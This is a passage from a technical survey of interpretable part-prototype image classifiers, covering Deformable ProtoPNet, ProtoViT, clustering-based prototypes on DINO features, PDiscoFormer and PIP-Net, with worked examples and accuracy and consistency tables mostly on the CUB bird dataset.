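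Donnelly and colleagues found that, without further constraints, a prototype often contained duplicate sub-prototypes. They therefore extended TesNet's orthogonality loss to all the sub-prototypes of a class. For a class with ten prototypes of four sub-prototypes each, the loss pushes all 40 vectors towards right angles with one another, including the four within each prototype.

This makes it hard for a prototype to represent one uniform part. Suppose the four pieces are exactly perpendicular, and the prototype lies on a plain white belly whose feature vectors all point in the same direction. The prototype's score, which is the average cosine between the pieces and that direction, then can't exceed 0.5. With nine pieces, the limit is 0.33. The score can reach 1 only where neighbouring features differ from each other as much as the pieces do, for example where a head meets a wing and the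 sky. The orthogonality loss removes duplicates by favouring prototypes that mix several things, although training makes the pieces only approximately perpendicular.

In the projection stage, the network replaces all the pieces of a prototype with features from a single training image, at fractional positions if necessary. A reader can then view the whole prototype on that image, with a 16 by 16 pixel box for each piece.

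### What the movement adds

Donnelly and colleagues trained each network with and without the shifts. The table gives percentage accuracy on uncropped CUB images. The "rigid" networks have the same losses and number of sub-prototypes as the "movable" ones.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Nine pieces, rigid | Nine pieces, movable | Four pieces, rigid | Four pieces, movable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
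| VGG-19 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

With four pieces, the rigid network is on average 4.9 points more accurate than ProtoPNet, and letting the pieces move adds less than 0.1. With nine pieces, movement adds 4 to 6 points on the two VGG backbones, where the rigid block did worse than ProtoPNet, and at most 0.6 on the others. On Stanford Dogs, movement similarly adds 3.1 points with VGG-19 and nothing with ResNet-152 or DenseNet-161. So rigidity seems to hurt accuracy for large blocks on the older backbones, but most of the improvement over ProtoPNet comes from other changes, such as the cosine similarity, the finer grid and the margin.

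The high figures for ResNet-50 have a separate cause. That backbone learned from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the others from ImageNet.

In further tests on ResNet-50, the margin and the orthogonality loss also had small effects. A movable network with neither reached 86.1 per cent accuracy. Adding only the orthogonality loss lowered this to 85.2, while adding the margin raised it to 86.4, with or without the orthogonality loss. The number of prototypes per class mattered much more. With nine-piece prototypes, accuracy rose from 81.5 per cent with one per class to 83.7 with three and 86.1 with six.

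None of these experiments measures whether each piece matches the same body part across photographs. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that some pieces match regions that show something else.

### Fractional offsets and transformer tokens

ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, succeeds Deformable ProtoPNet and shares two of its designers. Ma and colleagues argue that the earlier network's fractional offsets need a continuous feature space, so the method doesn't suit vision transformers, which output discrete tokens.

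The evidence suggests that the method can work on a transformer. On birds, Xue and colleagues' version came within five points of the plain DeiT and CaiT transformers. Zhu and colleagues trained the method on self-supervised backbones with five prototypes per class. It reached 88.14 per cent with the larger of two DINOv2 backbones, almost the same as ProtoPNet, and beat ProtoPNet by 2.8 points with the original DINO.

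The explanations were poor, however. On the larger DINOv2 backbone, the consistency score was 2.8 per cent and the distinctiveness score 10.3, so the prototypes seldom stayed on one part and mostly overlapped with each other. The offsets probably didn't cause this, because ProtoPNet has none and was even less consistent on the same backbone. The deformable version was also more consistent than ProtoPNet on the smaller DINOv2 backbone, at 11.7 against 4.1 per cent. The scores may somewhat understate the quality of the deformable version's explanations, because they depend on where a similarity map peaks. If that map is computed over prototype centres, its peak marks the middle of the prototype and not the places where its pieces match.

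A convolutional grid is also no more continuous than a grid of tokens. Both have a finite number of cells, and for some backbones Donnelly and colleagues interpolated a 7 by 7 grid to get their 14 by 14 one. The loss of minus signs is a more specific reason to expect trouble with tokens.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what a reader can see. A vector halfway between four tokens doesn't belong to any patch of the image, so no box shows exactly what the network compared. Convolutional backbones have this problem too, but in a transformer it is easy to fix by matching each sub-prototype with one whole token.

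### ProtoViT's feature tokens

ProtoViT does this. It uses transformers pretrained on labelled images (DeiT and CaiT) and gives each class ten prototypes of $K=4$ sub-prototypes. Before matching, it subtracts the class token from every patch token:

$$z_f^i=z_{\text{patch}}^i-z_{\text{class}} .$$

The subtraction removes what the patches have in common. Suppose a head token is (5, 2), a sky token is (5, −1) and the class token is (4, 0). The cosine between head and sky is 0.84, so a prototype for one would nearly match the other. After subtracting the class token, the tokens are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the cosine is −0.32.

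Ma and colleagues tested the effect by comparing a network with the subtraction to one without it. On a similarity scale from −4 to 4, the average match with prototypes of the correct class was 0.625 higher with the subtraction, and its lead over the best wrong class was 0.375 larger. Accuracy also improved by about a point.

However, the subtraction brings the class token into every comparison, so the box around a matched patch doesn't show everything that went into the match. Ma and colleagues' objection to ProtoPFormer's global prototypes therefore partly applies to ProtoViT too. The subtraction also made the matches move more in an adversarial test.

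### Greedy matching on a small grid

ProtoViT has no offset layers. For each prototype, it assigns sub-prototypes to tokens one pair at a time:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every token and every sub-prototype.
2. It picks the pair with the highest similarity.
3. It removes that token and that sub-prototype, and hides all tokens more than $r$ positions away from the chosen one, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. This is the adjacency mask.
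4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every sub-prototype has a token.

The following 3 by 3 grid shows the procedure for a tern-head prototype with two sub-prototypes, A for the crown and B for the beak. Each cell lists its similarity to A, then to B. The crown is in the top middle cell, the beak in the centre, and a foot at the bottom right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
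| Centre | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Bottom | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.75 |

Greedy matching starts with the highest of the 18 values, 0.90, and assigns A to the top middle cell, the crown. B can't reuse that cell. Its best remaining match is the foot, at 0.75, but with $r=1$ the mask hides the whole bottom row, so B takes the centre cell, the beak, at 0.70. The prototype's similarity is 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60. If each sub-prototype took its best cell, both would take the crown, and the crown would count twice (0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70).

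Greedy matching doesn't always find the best combination. If A's similarity to the centre cell were 0.85, placing A there and B on the crown would give a total of 1.65. The algorithm would still assign A to the crown first and get 1.60. The first pair also determines where the others can go, so a strong false match would pull the rest of the prototype towards it.

The mask measures distance from the most recently chosen token, so it keeps each piece next to the one before it but doesn't force the prototype into a compact block. With $K=4$ and $r=1$, the pieces can form a chain of four tokens, 64 pixels long. *ProtoVQA* (2025), a later system that answers questions about images, uses the same matching and describes the same rule.

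### Similar within a prototype, different between prototypes

Matching without reuse also lets ProtoViT drop a constraint from Deformable ProtoPNet, which had to keep its sub-prototypes at right angles to stop them from duplicating each other. In ProtoViT, even four identical sub-prototypes have to match four different tokens, so training can encourage the sub-prototypes within a prototype to be alike.

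The coherence loss does this. For $m$ prototypes,

$$L_{\text{coh}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k\ne s}\big(1-\cos(p_j^k,p_j^s)\big)\,q_j^k\,q_j^s ,$$

where $p_j^k$ is sub-prototype $k$ of prototype $j$, and $q_j^k$ is close to 1 if the network keeps that sub-prototype and close to 0 if it drops it. The loss depends only on the least similar pair in each prototype. A second term, the orthogonality loss, applies to whole prototypes. It joins the four pieces of each prototype into one long vector and pushes these long vectors towards right angles within a class.

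An example with two prototypes of two pieces each shows how the losses relate to each other. The last column is the loss that Deformable ProtoPNet would apply to the individual pieces, scaled here to pieces of length 1.

| Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Coherence loss | Orthogonality between prototypes | Orthogonality between all pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0 | satisfied | violated |
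| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | satisfied | violated |

If (1, 0) stands for head and (0, 1) for wing, the first row has a head prototype and a wing prototype, as a reader would want. Both of ProtoViT's losses allow this, but Deformable ProtoPNet's would penalize the two head pieces as duplicates. In the second row, both prototypes mix head and wing. Their long vectors are still perpendicular because the pieces are in a different order, so orthogonality between prototypes can't rule out this mixing, but the coherence loss does.

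Fully minimizing the coherence loss would make all four sub-prototypes identical. The prototype would then be a single vector that matches a patch of four connected tokens, with a flexible outline but no separate parts. In practice the coherence loss has a small weight, 0.003, and the cluster loss acts only on the best-matching sub-prototype.

### Slots and the four training stages

Some features are too small to fill four tokens, so ProtoViT learns a number $v$, called a slot, for each sub-prototype and converts it into the indicator $q=1/(1+e^{-100v})$. The factor of 100 makes $q$ act almost like a switch, with $v=0.03$ giving 0.95 and $v=-0.03$ giving 0.05. The prototype's similarity is the sum over the sub-prototypes it keeps, multiplied by $K$ and divided by the number kept. If four sub-prototypes match at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the sum is 2.85. Dropping the last one reduces the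 sum to 2.55, which is then rescaled to 3.40. A prototype with fewer sub-prototypes can therefore score as highly as one with four.

Training has four stages:

1. The network trains the backbone and the prototypes for 15 epochs (passes through the training images), with all slots switched on. For the first five, the backbone hardly changes.
2. It freezes everything except the slots and trains them for ten epochs on the classification error and a weaker coherence loss. A strong one would switch off too many slots, since a prototype with one piece has no incoherence.
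3. It rounds each indicator to 0 or 1 and projects each prototype onto the most similar set of tokens from the training images.
4. It retrains only the last layer, as ProtoPNet does, for 15 epochs.

Unlike ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT keeps projection. Ma and colleagues suspect that projection hurt ProtoPFormer because its prototypes were too far from any real patch, and they use the cluster loss to keep ProtoViT's prototypes close to real patches. After projection, every sub-prototype corresponds to one token, which the software can show as an exact 16 by 16 pixel box without enlarging a coarse map.

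This precision can help reveal possible labeling errors. ProtoViT classified a test image labeled "summer tanager" as a scarlet tanager. The bird has black wings, which summer tanagers don't have, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the label was probably wrong. But they concede that even an exact box may not contain everything that influenced the matched token.

### The number of sub-prototypes

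Ma and colleagues chose $K=4$ so that a prototype would cover the same share of the image as one cell of ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid. They also tried $K=5$ and $K=6$ on CUB with DeiT-Small, using the best mask radius for each.

| Sub-prototypes $K$ | Mask radius $r$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 85.37 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 85.33 ± 0.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 85.26 ± 0.15 |

The differences are within the reported margins, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer one setting. In the displayed examples, more pieces helped cover large features such as a tail or a white belly but were often unnecessary for beaks and heads.

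The larger radii weaken the mask considerably. With six pieces and a radius of 3, a chain of matches can extend over 15 positions, but the grid is only 14 tokens wide. A prototype could therefore have one piece at the left edge of the photograph and another at the right, connected only by the similarity of the pieces.

### Failures without the mask or the coherence loss

Ma and colleagues show the effect of removing either constraint. Without the mask, a prototype correctly placed one piece on the beak of a least tern but others on its feet. At the scale of a single token, a slim foot looks much like a slim beak. In another photograph, a prototype for the red feet of a pigeon guillemot included their reflection in the water. The coherence loss can't prevent either error because the confused features look alike.

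Without the coherence loss, the mask still keeps the pieces next to each other, but they can cover different body parts. One prototype for the myrtle warbler combined wing and belly, and one for the painted bunting combined head and wing. With the loss, the warbler prototype covered only the striped belly.

Accuracy stays about the same without them, and both versions of the network mistook a black tern for a pigeon guillemot. The complete ProtoViT at least compared the tern's feet with the guillemot's, so a reader could understand the mistake. However, a handful of selected photographs can't show how often such errors occur.

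### What people made of the prototypes

Ma and colleagues also ran a user study with ten people at US colleges, all with some background in machine learning. They saw ten randomly chosen bird photographs with explanations from ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoViT. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 4 how well they understood the reasoning and how confident they were in that judgement. The two ratings were multiplied to give a score of up to 16. ProtoViT averaged 13.42, and the other two networks averaged 5.76 and 8.67. Most participants also ranked ProtoViT first for coherence and clarity.

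Their comments suggest why. Most said that ProtoPNet's boxes were too broad to show which part the network was using, and that Deformable ProtoPNet located parts less accurately. ProtoViT's small boxes made it easy to tell a head from feet.

The advantage over ProtoPNet is large, but the reported p-values, around $10^{-20}$, probably overstate the certainty. With ten participants, values that small suggest the test treated every rating as independent, although ratings by the same person tend to be similar. The study also measured only how well people felt they understood an explanation, not whether they could predict what the network would do or spot its errors.

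A separate study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), supports the low opinion of Deformable ProtoPNet. Annotators chose the more interpretable of two prototypes from different networks. They preferred ProtoPNet's prototypes to Deformable ProtoPNet's in about 69 per cent of comparisons, so movable parts alone don't make a prototype easier to understand.

### Parts that are missing from the image

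ProtoViT uses the same slots for every photograph. If a prototype has four pieces for a tail and a branch hides half of the tail, all four pieces still have to match something. The mask keeps the matches nearby, but the nearest free token may show the branch.

Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, address this problem for photographs from camera traps. A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, and a sub-prototype for the other horn then ends up on the background. During training, this also pulls the sub-prototype towards features of the habitat. Their network lets a sub-prototype opt out of an image by means of a gate:

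$$g_k=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\max_n s_{kn}-\alpha}{0.1}\right),$$

where $s_{kn}$ is the cosine similarity between sub-prototype $k$ and token $n$, and $\alpha$ is a learned threshold that starts at 0.2. At that threshold, a sub-prototype whose best match is 0.5 keeps 95 per cent of its weight, and one whose best match is 0 keeps 12 per cent. The prototype's score is the average over all its pieces, including those that opt out, so a missing part still lowers the score. ProtoViT's rescaling has the opposite effect for the pieces it drops.

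The gazelle network also replaces greedy matching with a joint assignment. Each sub-prototype spreads its weight over the tokens, and if several sub-prototypes put weight on the same token, it counts less toward each. Two sub-prototypes can still share a token, which is sensible if a distant gazelle's head occupies only one. The network uses no adjacency mask or coherence loss. Each prototype starts as a cluster of 4 to 12 similar tokens from a single training image, so its sub-prototypes are alike from the start.

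With a frozen DINOv3 backbone, the network reached a macro-F1 of 0.878 (a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the two sexes), about as good as a plain linear classifier on the same features. The strongest prototypes fell on horns, neck and body. The test set has only 240 images and two classes, so it is hard to tell how well the gate would work with 200 species of birds.

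## Prototypes found by clustering self-supervised features

The gazelle network builds prototypes from clusters of similar patch tokens. This works only if patches that show the same part already lie close together in feature space. A prototype can then be the mean of a cluster, whereas ProtoPNet trains each prototype as a weight of the network. Zhu and colleagues built a classifier for all 200 CUB species from such means, then measured how tuning the backbone for accuracy affected the prototypes.

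### Patches that group by body part

DINO's training doesn't guarantee that two beaks get similar vectors. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do by running ten photographs from each of five animal categories through two vision transformers. Both had the same architecture and training images, but one was trained with labels and the other with DINO. In a two-dimensional plot of the patch vectors, those from the DINO model grouped mainly by body part, across different animals, while those from the label-trained model grouped mostly by class, regardless of the part.

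The backbone's architecture and training both seem to matter. Amir and colleagues also used each backbone to outline the main objects in sets of related photographs. The DINO transformer's outlines overlapped the true ones by 75.0 per cent, while a ResNet trained with DINO, a label-trained transformer and a label-trained ResNet all scored between 37 and 40 per cent. This test covered whole objects, though, and did not measure performance on parts.

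To find parts, Amir and colleagues used k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. The first pass separated birds from background, and the second divided the bird patches into parts. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters group pairs of locations on the same annotated part and separate pairs on different parts, with 0 for random clusters and 100 for a perfect match. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 26.1 for this method with 16 parts on CUB. The score rose to 35.1 when they repeated the method with DINOv2 and took the bird's outline from a separate segmentation model.

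They trace part of the remaining error to the patch grid. Of 26,459 patches on objects, 21.9 per cent contained more than one part, and patches near a boundary between parts tended to match any one part less clearly. Clustering regions that follow contrast edges, instead of square patches, raised the score to 46.0. The DINO features therefore sort patches by part only roughly.

### Balanced clusters for each species

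Zhu and colleagues cluster the patches of each species separately, so each prototype stands for one part of one species. Before clustering, they discard the background using the first principal component of a batch of patch tokens, which is the direction along which the tokens vary most. In DINO features this direction mainly separates object from background, so a threshold along it gives a rough outline of the bird.

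The second step assigns the remaining $N$ patches of a species to its $K$ prototypes. If each patch simply went to the most similar prototype, one prototype could collect them all and the rest would go unused. Zhu and colleagues therefore require every prototype to receive the same number of patches. They take this rule from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, who used it to label every pixel of an image. With $A_{ik}$ for the share of patch $i$ that goes to prototype $k$, and all vectors scaled to length 1, the problem is

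$$\max_A\;\sum_{i,k}A_{ik}\,f_i^\top p_k+\kappa\,h(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k A_{ik}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{ik}=\frac NK .$$

The entropy $h(A)$ spreads the shares out, and the small constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly. With this term, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm solves the problem quickly. It starts from the values $e^{f_i^\top p_k/\kappa}$ and alternately rescales them so that each prototype's shares add up to $N/K$ and each patch's shares add up to 1.

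Suppose a sparrow has four patches and two prototypes, A and B, and all four patches are more similar to A than to B. The table shows A's share of each patch for $\kappa=0.05$, the value Zhou and colleagues use, and B gets the remainder.

| Patch | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | A's share at the start | After one round | After three rounds | Fully balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
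| Beak | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Wing | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Tail | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 3.60 | 2.60 | 2.16 | 2.00 |

At the start, A's shares total 3.60 and B's total 0.40, but each should total 2. The first rescaling multiplies A's shares by 0.56 and B's by about 5.0. For the wing, this turns 0.73 and 0.27 into 0.41 and 1.35. Dividing by their sum, 1.76, gives 0.23 for A and 0.77 for B. The algorithm repeats both steps until the totals settle, although Zhou and colleagues stop after three rounds. Crown and beak end up mainly with A, and wing and tail with B. That assignment has a total similarity of 2.90, compared with 3.05 if all four were assigned to A, so keeping B in use lowers the total only slightly.

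The equal shares are a strong assumption, because a belly covers far more patches than a beak. An exact balance would split large parts between prototypes and merge small ones. Zhu and colleagues also train on random batches of 128 images. With 200 species, about 70% of the species in a batch appear in only one photograph. The balance then has to hold within that photograph, even if the bird has turned its head away.

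But the balance probably explains why the prototypes rarely coincide. Zhu and colleagues report a distinctiveness score of 94.5 per cent, more than twice TesNet's score on DINOv2.

### Updating the prototypes and scoring a class

After each batch, the prototype moves a little towards the mean $\bar f_k$ of the patches assigned to it:

$$p_k\leftarrow\mu\,p_k+(1-\mu)\,\bar f_k .$$

Zhou and colleagues set $\mu=0.999$, so a prototype keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value at each step. If $\mu$ were 0.9, a patch mean of (0, 1) would move the prototype from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.54, 0.82). The slow update connects photographs that never appear in the same batch. Once a prototype lies near the head patches of a species, the head patches in the next photograph will tend to be assigned to it.

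Equations 2, 5 and 8 in Zhu and colleagues' paper (the balance constraints, this update and a later contrastive loss) seem to contain slips. Zhou and colleagues, whom they cite, print consistent versions of all three, and the pseudo-code in Zhu and colleagues' supplement matches the update above.

The score of class $c$ is a weighted average of its prototypes' best matches:

$$z_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{c,k}\,\max_i\,\cos(f_i,p_{c,k}),$$

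with weights that start out equal. In the pseudo-code, the maximum runs over all patches, including those that the background step discarded. ProtoPFormer's mask could hide a match with the sea or sky, but this one can't, because it affects only the clustering. A cluster mean isn't a real patch, so the software shows the most similar training patch in its place.

### Tuning the backbone around fixed prototypes

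Features that group by body part across different animals can make similar species hard to classify, because the heads of two sparrow species may be almost as close together in feature space as two heads of the same species. The second stage of training therefore keeps the prototypes fixed and adapts the features.

Zhu and colleagues do this by inserting extra transformer blocks and training only those, while the original blocks stay frozen. An ordinary block adds the outputs of its attention and fully connected layers to the tokens that enter it. Each new block is a copy of an existing one, but with the last weights of both parts set to zero. It therefore adds nothing at first, and tuning starts from exactly the pretrained features. When they retrained older prototype networks on the same backbones, Zhu and colleagues inserted three such blocks, after the 4th, 8th and 12th original blocks.

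The training loss combines the classification error with a contrastive loss on individual patches. In Zhou and colleagues' form, a patch $f$ that belongs to prototype $p^+$ contributes

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{f^\top p^+/\tau}}{e^{f^\top p^+/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{f^\top p^-/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all other prototypes, including those of the same class, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If a head patch has a similarity of 0.8 to its head prototype and 0.6 to the only other prototype, a wing, its loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.7, the loss is 0.69. The classification error makes no such distinction between parts, because any patch that raises the right class's score will do.

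Tuning changes the patch features but not the prototypes, so the prototypes are no longer the means of their patches. The contrastive loss keeps the patch features close to their prototypes.

### What tuning for accuracy does to the parts

Zhu and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time on CUB with DINOv2.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No foreground extraction | 64.29 | 28.40 |
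| Backbone left frozen | 77.96 | 63.74 |
| Tuned without the contrastive loss | 90.78 | 55.61 |
| Full method | 91.02 | 66.40 |

The second row tests the features most directly, because training changes only the cluster means in that version. Nearly 64 per cent of its prototypes are consistent. ProtoPNet on DINOv2 was ten points more accurate, but almost none of its prototypes were consistent. The features evidently contain the parts, but ordinary prototype training doesn't find them.

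Tuning for classification alone then raises accuracy by 12.8 points but lowers consistency by 8.1. This fits Amir and colleagues' plot, in which features trained with labels group by class instead of by part, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Adding the contrastive loss raises consistency by 10.8 points and accuracy by only 0.24, so comparing the last two versions by accuracy alone would give almost no reason to include the loss that keeps the parts coherent.

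In the first row, leaving out foreground extraction seems to lower accuracy by 27 points, which is oddly large. In another comparison, in the supplement, the version without foreground extraction reaches 88.42 per cent accuracy with a consistency of 29.67. The 64.29 was probably measured before tuning. If so, tuning raised accuracy by 24 points, recovering nearly all of the loss, but left consistency unchanged, and most prototypes still failed to stay on one part.

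The balanced assignment suggests why the background does so much damage. If a bird fills 30 per cent of the patches and five prototypes share all of them equally, the bird's patches are only enough for one and a half prototypes. The method of finding the foreground matters too:

| Foreground method | Accuracy (%) | Consistency score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 29.67 |
| Feature map of a small convolutional network | 88.76 | 51.01 |
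| Attention rollout, as in ProtoPFormer | 90.75 | 61.90 |
| First principal component | 90.82 | 66.40 |

*DisParQ* (2026) reports a sharper conflict between accuracy and part quality on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with annotated part outlines. Its experiments include ProtoQuant, which clusters features into a prototype vocabulary. Fine-tuning the backbone with class labels raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features from 85.2 to 89.1 per cent, but reduced the overlap between the discovered and annotated parts from 33.7 to 9.3 per cent. Fine-tuning also made PIP-Net's parts worse on PartImageNet, but slightly improved how well they located annotated points on CUB.

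Leaving the backbone frozen avoids the conflict. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues keep DINOv3 unchanged and add no layers between it and the prototypes, partly to avoid overfitting a small set of gazelle photographs. They lose little accuracy this way with two classes, but on 200 species Zhu and colleagues' frozen version was 13 points less accurate than their tuned one.

Self-supervised features aren't the only route to coherent clusters, since MGProto's were even more consistent on a convolutional backbone trained with labels.

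### PDiscoFormer and the shape of parts

Zhu and colleagues cluster patches without using their position in the image. Most earlier methods for discovering parts used position and assumed that parts are small and compact. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024) argue in *PDiscoFormer* that self-supervised transformers make this assumption unnecessary.

PDiscoFormer looks for a small number of parts that all classes share, such as 4, 8 or 16 for birds, and learns them from class labels alone. It trains $K+1$ prototypes, one of them for the background, and divides each patch token $z_{ij}$ among them according to distance:

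$$a^k_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_{ij}-p_k\rVert^2+\gamma_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1}e^{-\lVert z_{ij}-p_l\rVert^2+\gamma_l}} .$$

The $\gamma$ terms are random noise, and together with a separate entropy loss they lead the network to assign each patch to a single part. The network then averages the tokens of each part, weighted by their assignment shares, and a linear classifier scores the averages. Its maps show where the wing is, but the evidence for a species lies in the classifier's weights, so unlike a part-prototype network, it gives the reader no example wing to compare.

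Its predecessor, PDiscoNet, used a concentration loss, which penalises a part's map for spreading out around its centre, much as ProtoPFormer's spread penalty does. That suits a beak but not a snake, or a photograph with several flowers. PDiscoFormer replaces it with a total variation loss, which adds up the changes between neighbouring positions:

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\frac1{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{i,j}\big|\nabla a^k_{ij}\big| ,$$

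where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. For a map of zeros and ones, this amounts to the length of the part's boundary. The next table compares the two ideas on four made-up parts of 16 patches each. Spread is the sum of the horizontal and vertical variances.

| Part | Spread | Boundary length |
|---|---|---|
| One 4 by 4 block | 2.5 | 16 |
| One 2 by 8 strip | 5.5 | 20 |
| Two 2 by 4 blocks, ten patches apart | 26.5 | 24 |
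| 16 separate patches with gaps of one patch | 10.0 | 64 |

A penalty on spread is higher for two flowers than for a scatter of specks, whereas total variation is higher for the specks, regardless of the distance between the flowers.

Whether the looser assumption helps depends on the backbone. Aniraj and colleagues tested both losses on both kinds of backbone, and the table gives the results for 16 parts on CUB.

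| Backbone | Concentration: Rand index | Accuracy (%) | Total variation: Rand index | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2 transformer | 43.4 | 84.0 | 55.8 | 88.7 |

On ResNet-101, dropping the compactness assumption more than halved the Rand index. On a dataset of flowers, training collapsed, with accuracies of 5 to 8 per cent. Aniraj and colleagues explain that a convolutional backbone needs fine-tuning throughout to classify well, whereas DINOv2 can stay almost entirely frozen. In their account, the fine-tuning erases most of what the backbone learned about parts in pretraining, so the loss has to supply the structure.

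However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision, because the two backbones also differ in architecture, training images and amount of tuning. Testing a label-trained transformer would have separated some of these causes, but Aniraj and colleagues didn't do so.

With the old loss, the new backbone raised the Rand index by five points but lowered accuracy by three and a half. On the flowers, the network with DINOv2, the concentration loss and eight parts classified 97.4 per cent of the test images correctly, although its parts overlapped the flowers by only 13.2 per cent. PDiscoFormer raised the overlap to 69.6 per cent and accuracy to 99.6 per cent.

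Aniraj and colleagues also removed individual components, using 16 parts on CUB and 25 on PartImageNet.

| Removed component | CUB: Rand index | Accuracy (%) | PartImageNet: Rand index | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 88.7 | 59.3 | 90.8 |
| Total variation loss | 51.8 | 80.2 | 25.4 | 90.5 |
| Equivariance loss | 30.6 | 83.7 | 54.2 | 90.5 |
| Presence loss for object parts | 34.3 | 89.0 | 58.3 | 91.1 |
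| Separate rescaling of each part's vector | 50.6 | 69.7 | 40.7 | 89.7 |

The equivariance loss requires the model to find the same parts after an image is shifted, rotated or resized, and the presence loss requires every part to appear somewhere in each batch. On birds, both affect part quality far more than the total variation loss does, presumably because most bird parts are already compact. On PartImageNet, which includes snakes and aeroplanes, removing the total variation loss cuts the Rand index by more than half and barely changes accuracy. Removing the presence loss makes the bird classifier slightly more accurate but its parts worse. By contrast, removing the rescaling lowers accuracy on birds by 19 points and the Rand index by only five.

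Tuning did less harm in PDiscoFormer than in Zhu and colleagues' version without the contrastive loss. Aniraj and colleagues train only the backbone's position embeddings, class token and a few other tokens that don't correspond to patches. Compared with a fully frozen backbone, this raised the Rand index for 16 bird parts from 50.0 to 55.8 and accuracy from 85.1 to 88.7 per cent, but both scores fell slightly on PartImageNet with eight parts. PDiscoFormer keeps its losses on the part maps throughout tuning, as Zhu and colleagues' full method does with its contrastive loss.

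Finding the parts may not require class labels. In Rawlekar and colleagues' comparison, MPAE has the highest Rand index for 16 parts on CUB, at 66.6. This network learns parts by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, without using species labels.

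## Shared prototype vocabularies on frozen backbones

A network with separate prototypes for each of 200 species needs a new black-beak prototype for every species that has a black beak. A shared vocabulary avoids this repetition by using a single set of prototypes for all classes. A reader then has far fewer prototypes to inspect, and the network can fit them to photographs of every species at once, even without labels. This approach suits a frozen backbone because self-supervised features already group roughly by part, and a small number of added weights may be enough to pick out the groups.

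A beak prototype that fifty species share can't identify any one of them, so the network has to recognize a species from a combination of prototypes. People may also find shared prototypes harder to interpret. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, did significantly worse than ProtoPNet. But ProtoPool also learns which prototypes go with which class, so sharing may not be the only cause.

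### PIP-Net and the two-view loss

Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to avoid the mistake in their clip-art example, where one prototype stands for both a sun and a dog. Its convolutional backbone is trained with the rest of the network, but later networks with frozen backbones reuse much of the design.

PIP-Net treats each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype rather than storing prototype vectors, so it has 768 prototypes with ConvNeXt-Tiny. At each position, a softmax turns the 768 values into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the image.

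For the first ten epochs, training uses no class labels. PIP-Net takes two altered copies of each photograph and compares the shares $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ at matching positions $i$:

$$L_{\text{view}}=-\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\log\big(z'_i\cdot z''_i\big).$$

The table shows this loss for a single position and three prototypes.

| Shares in the first copy | Shares in the second copy | Inner product | Loss |
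|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The loss is zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. In the second row the copies agree exactly, but the loss isn't zero because each splits the patch between two prototypes.

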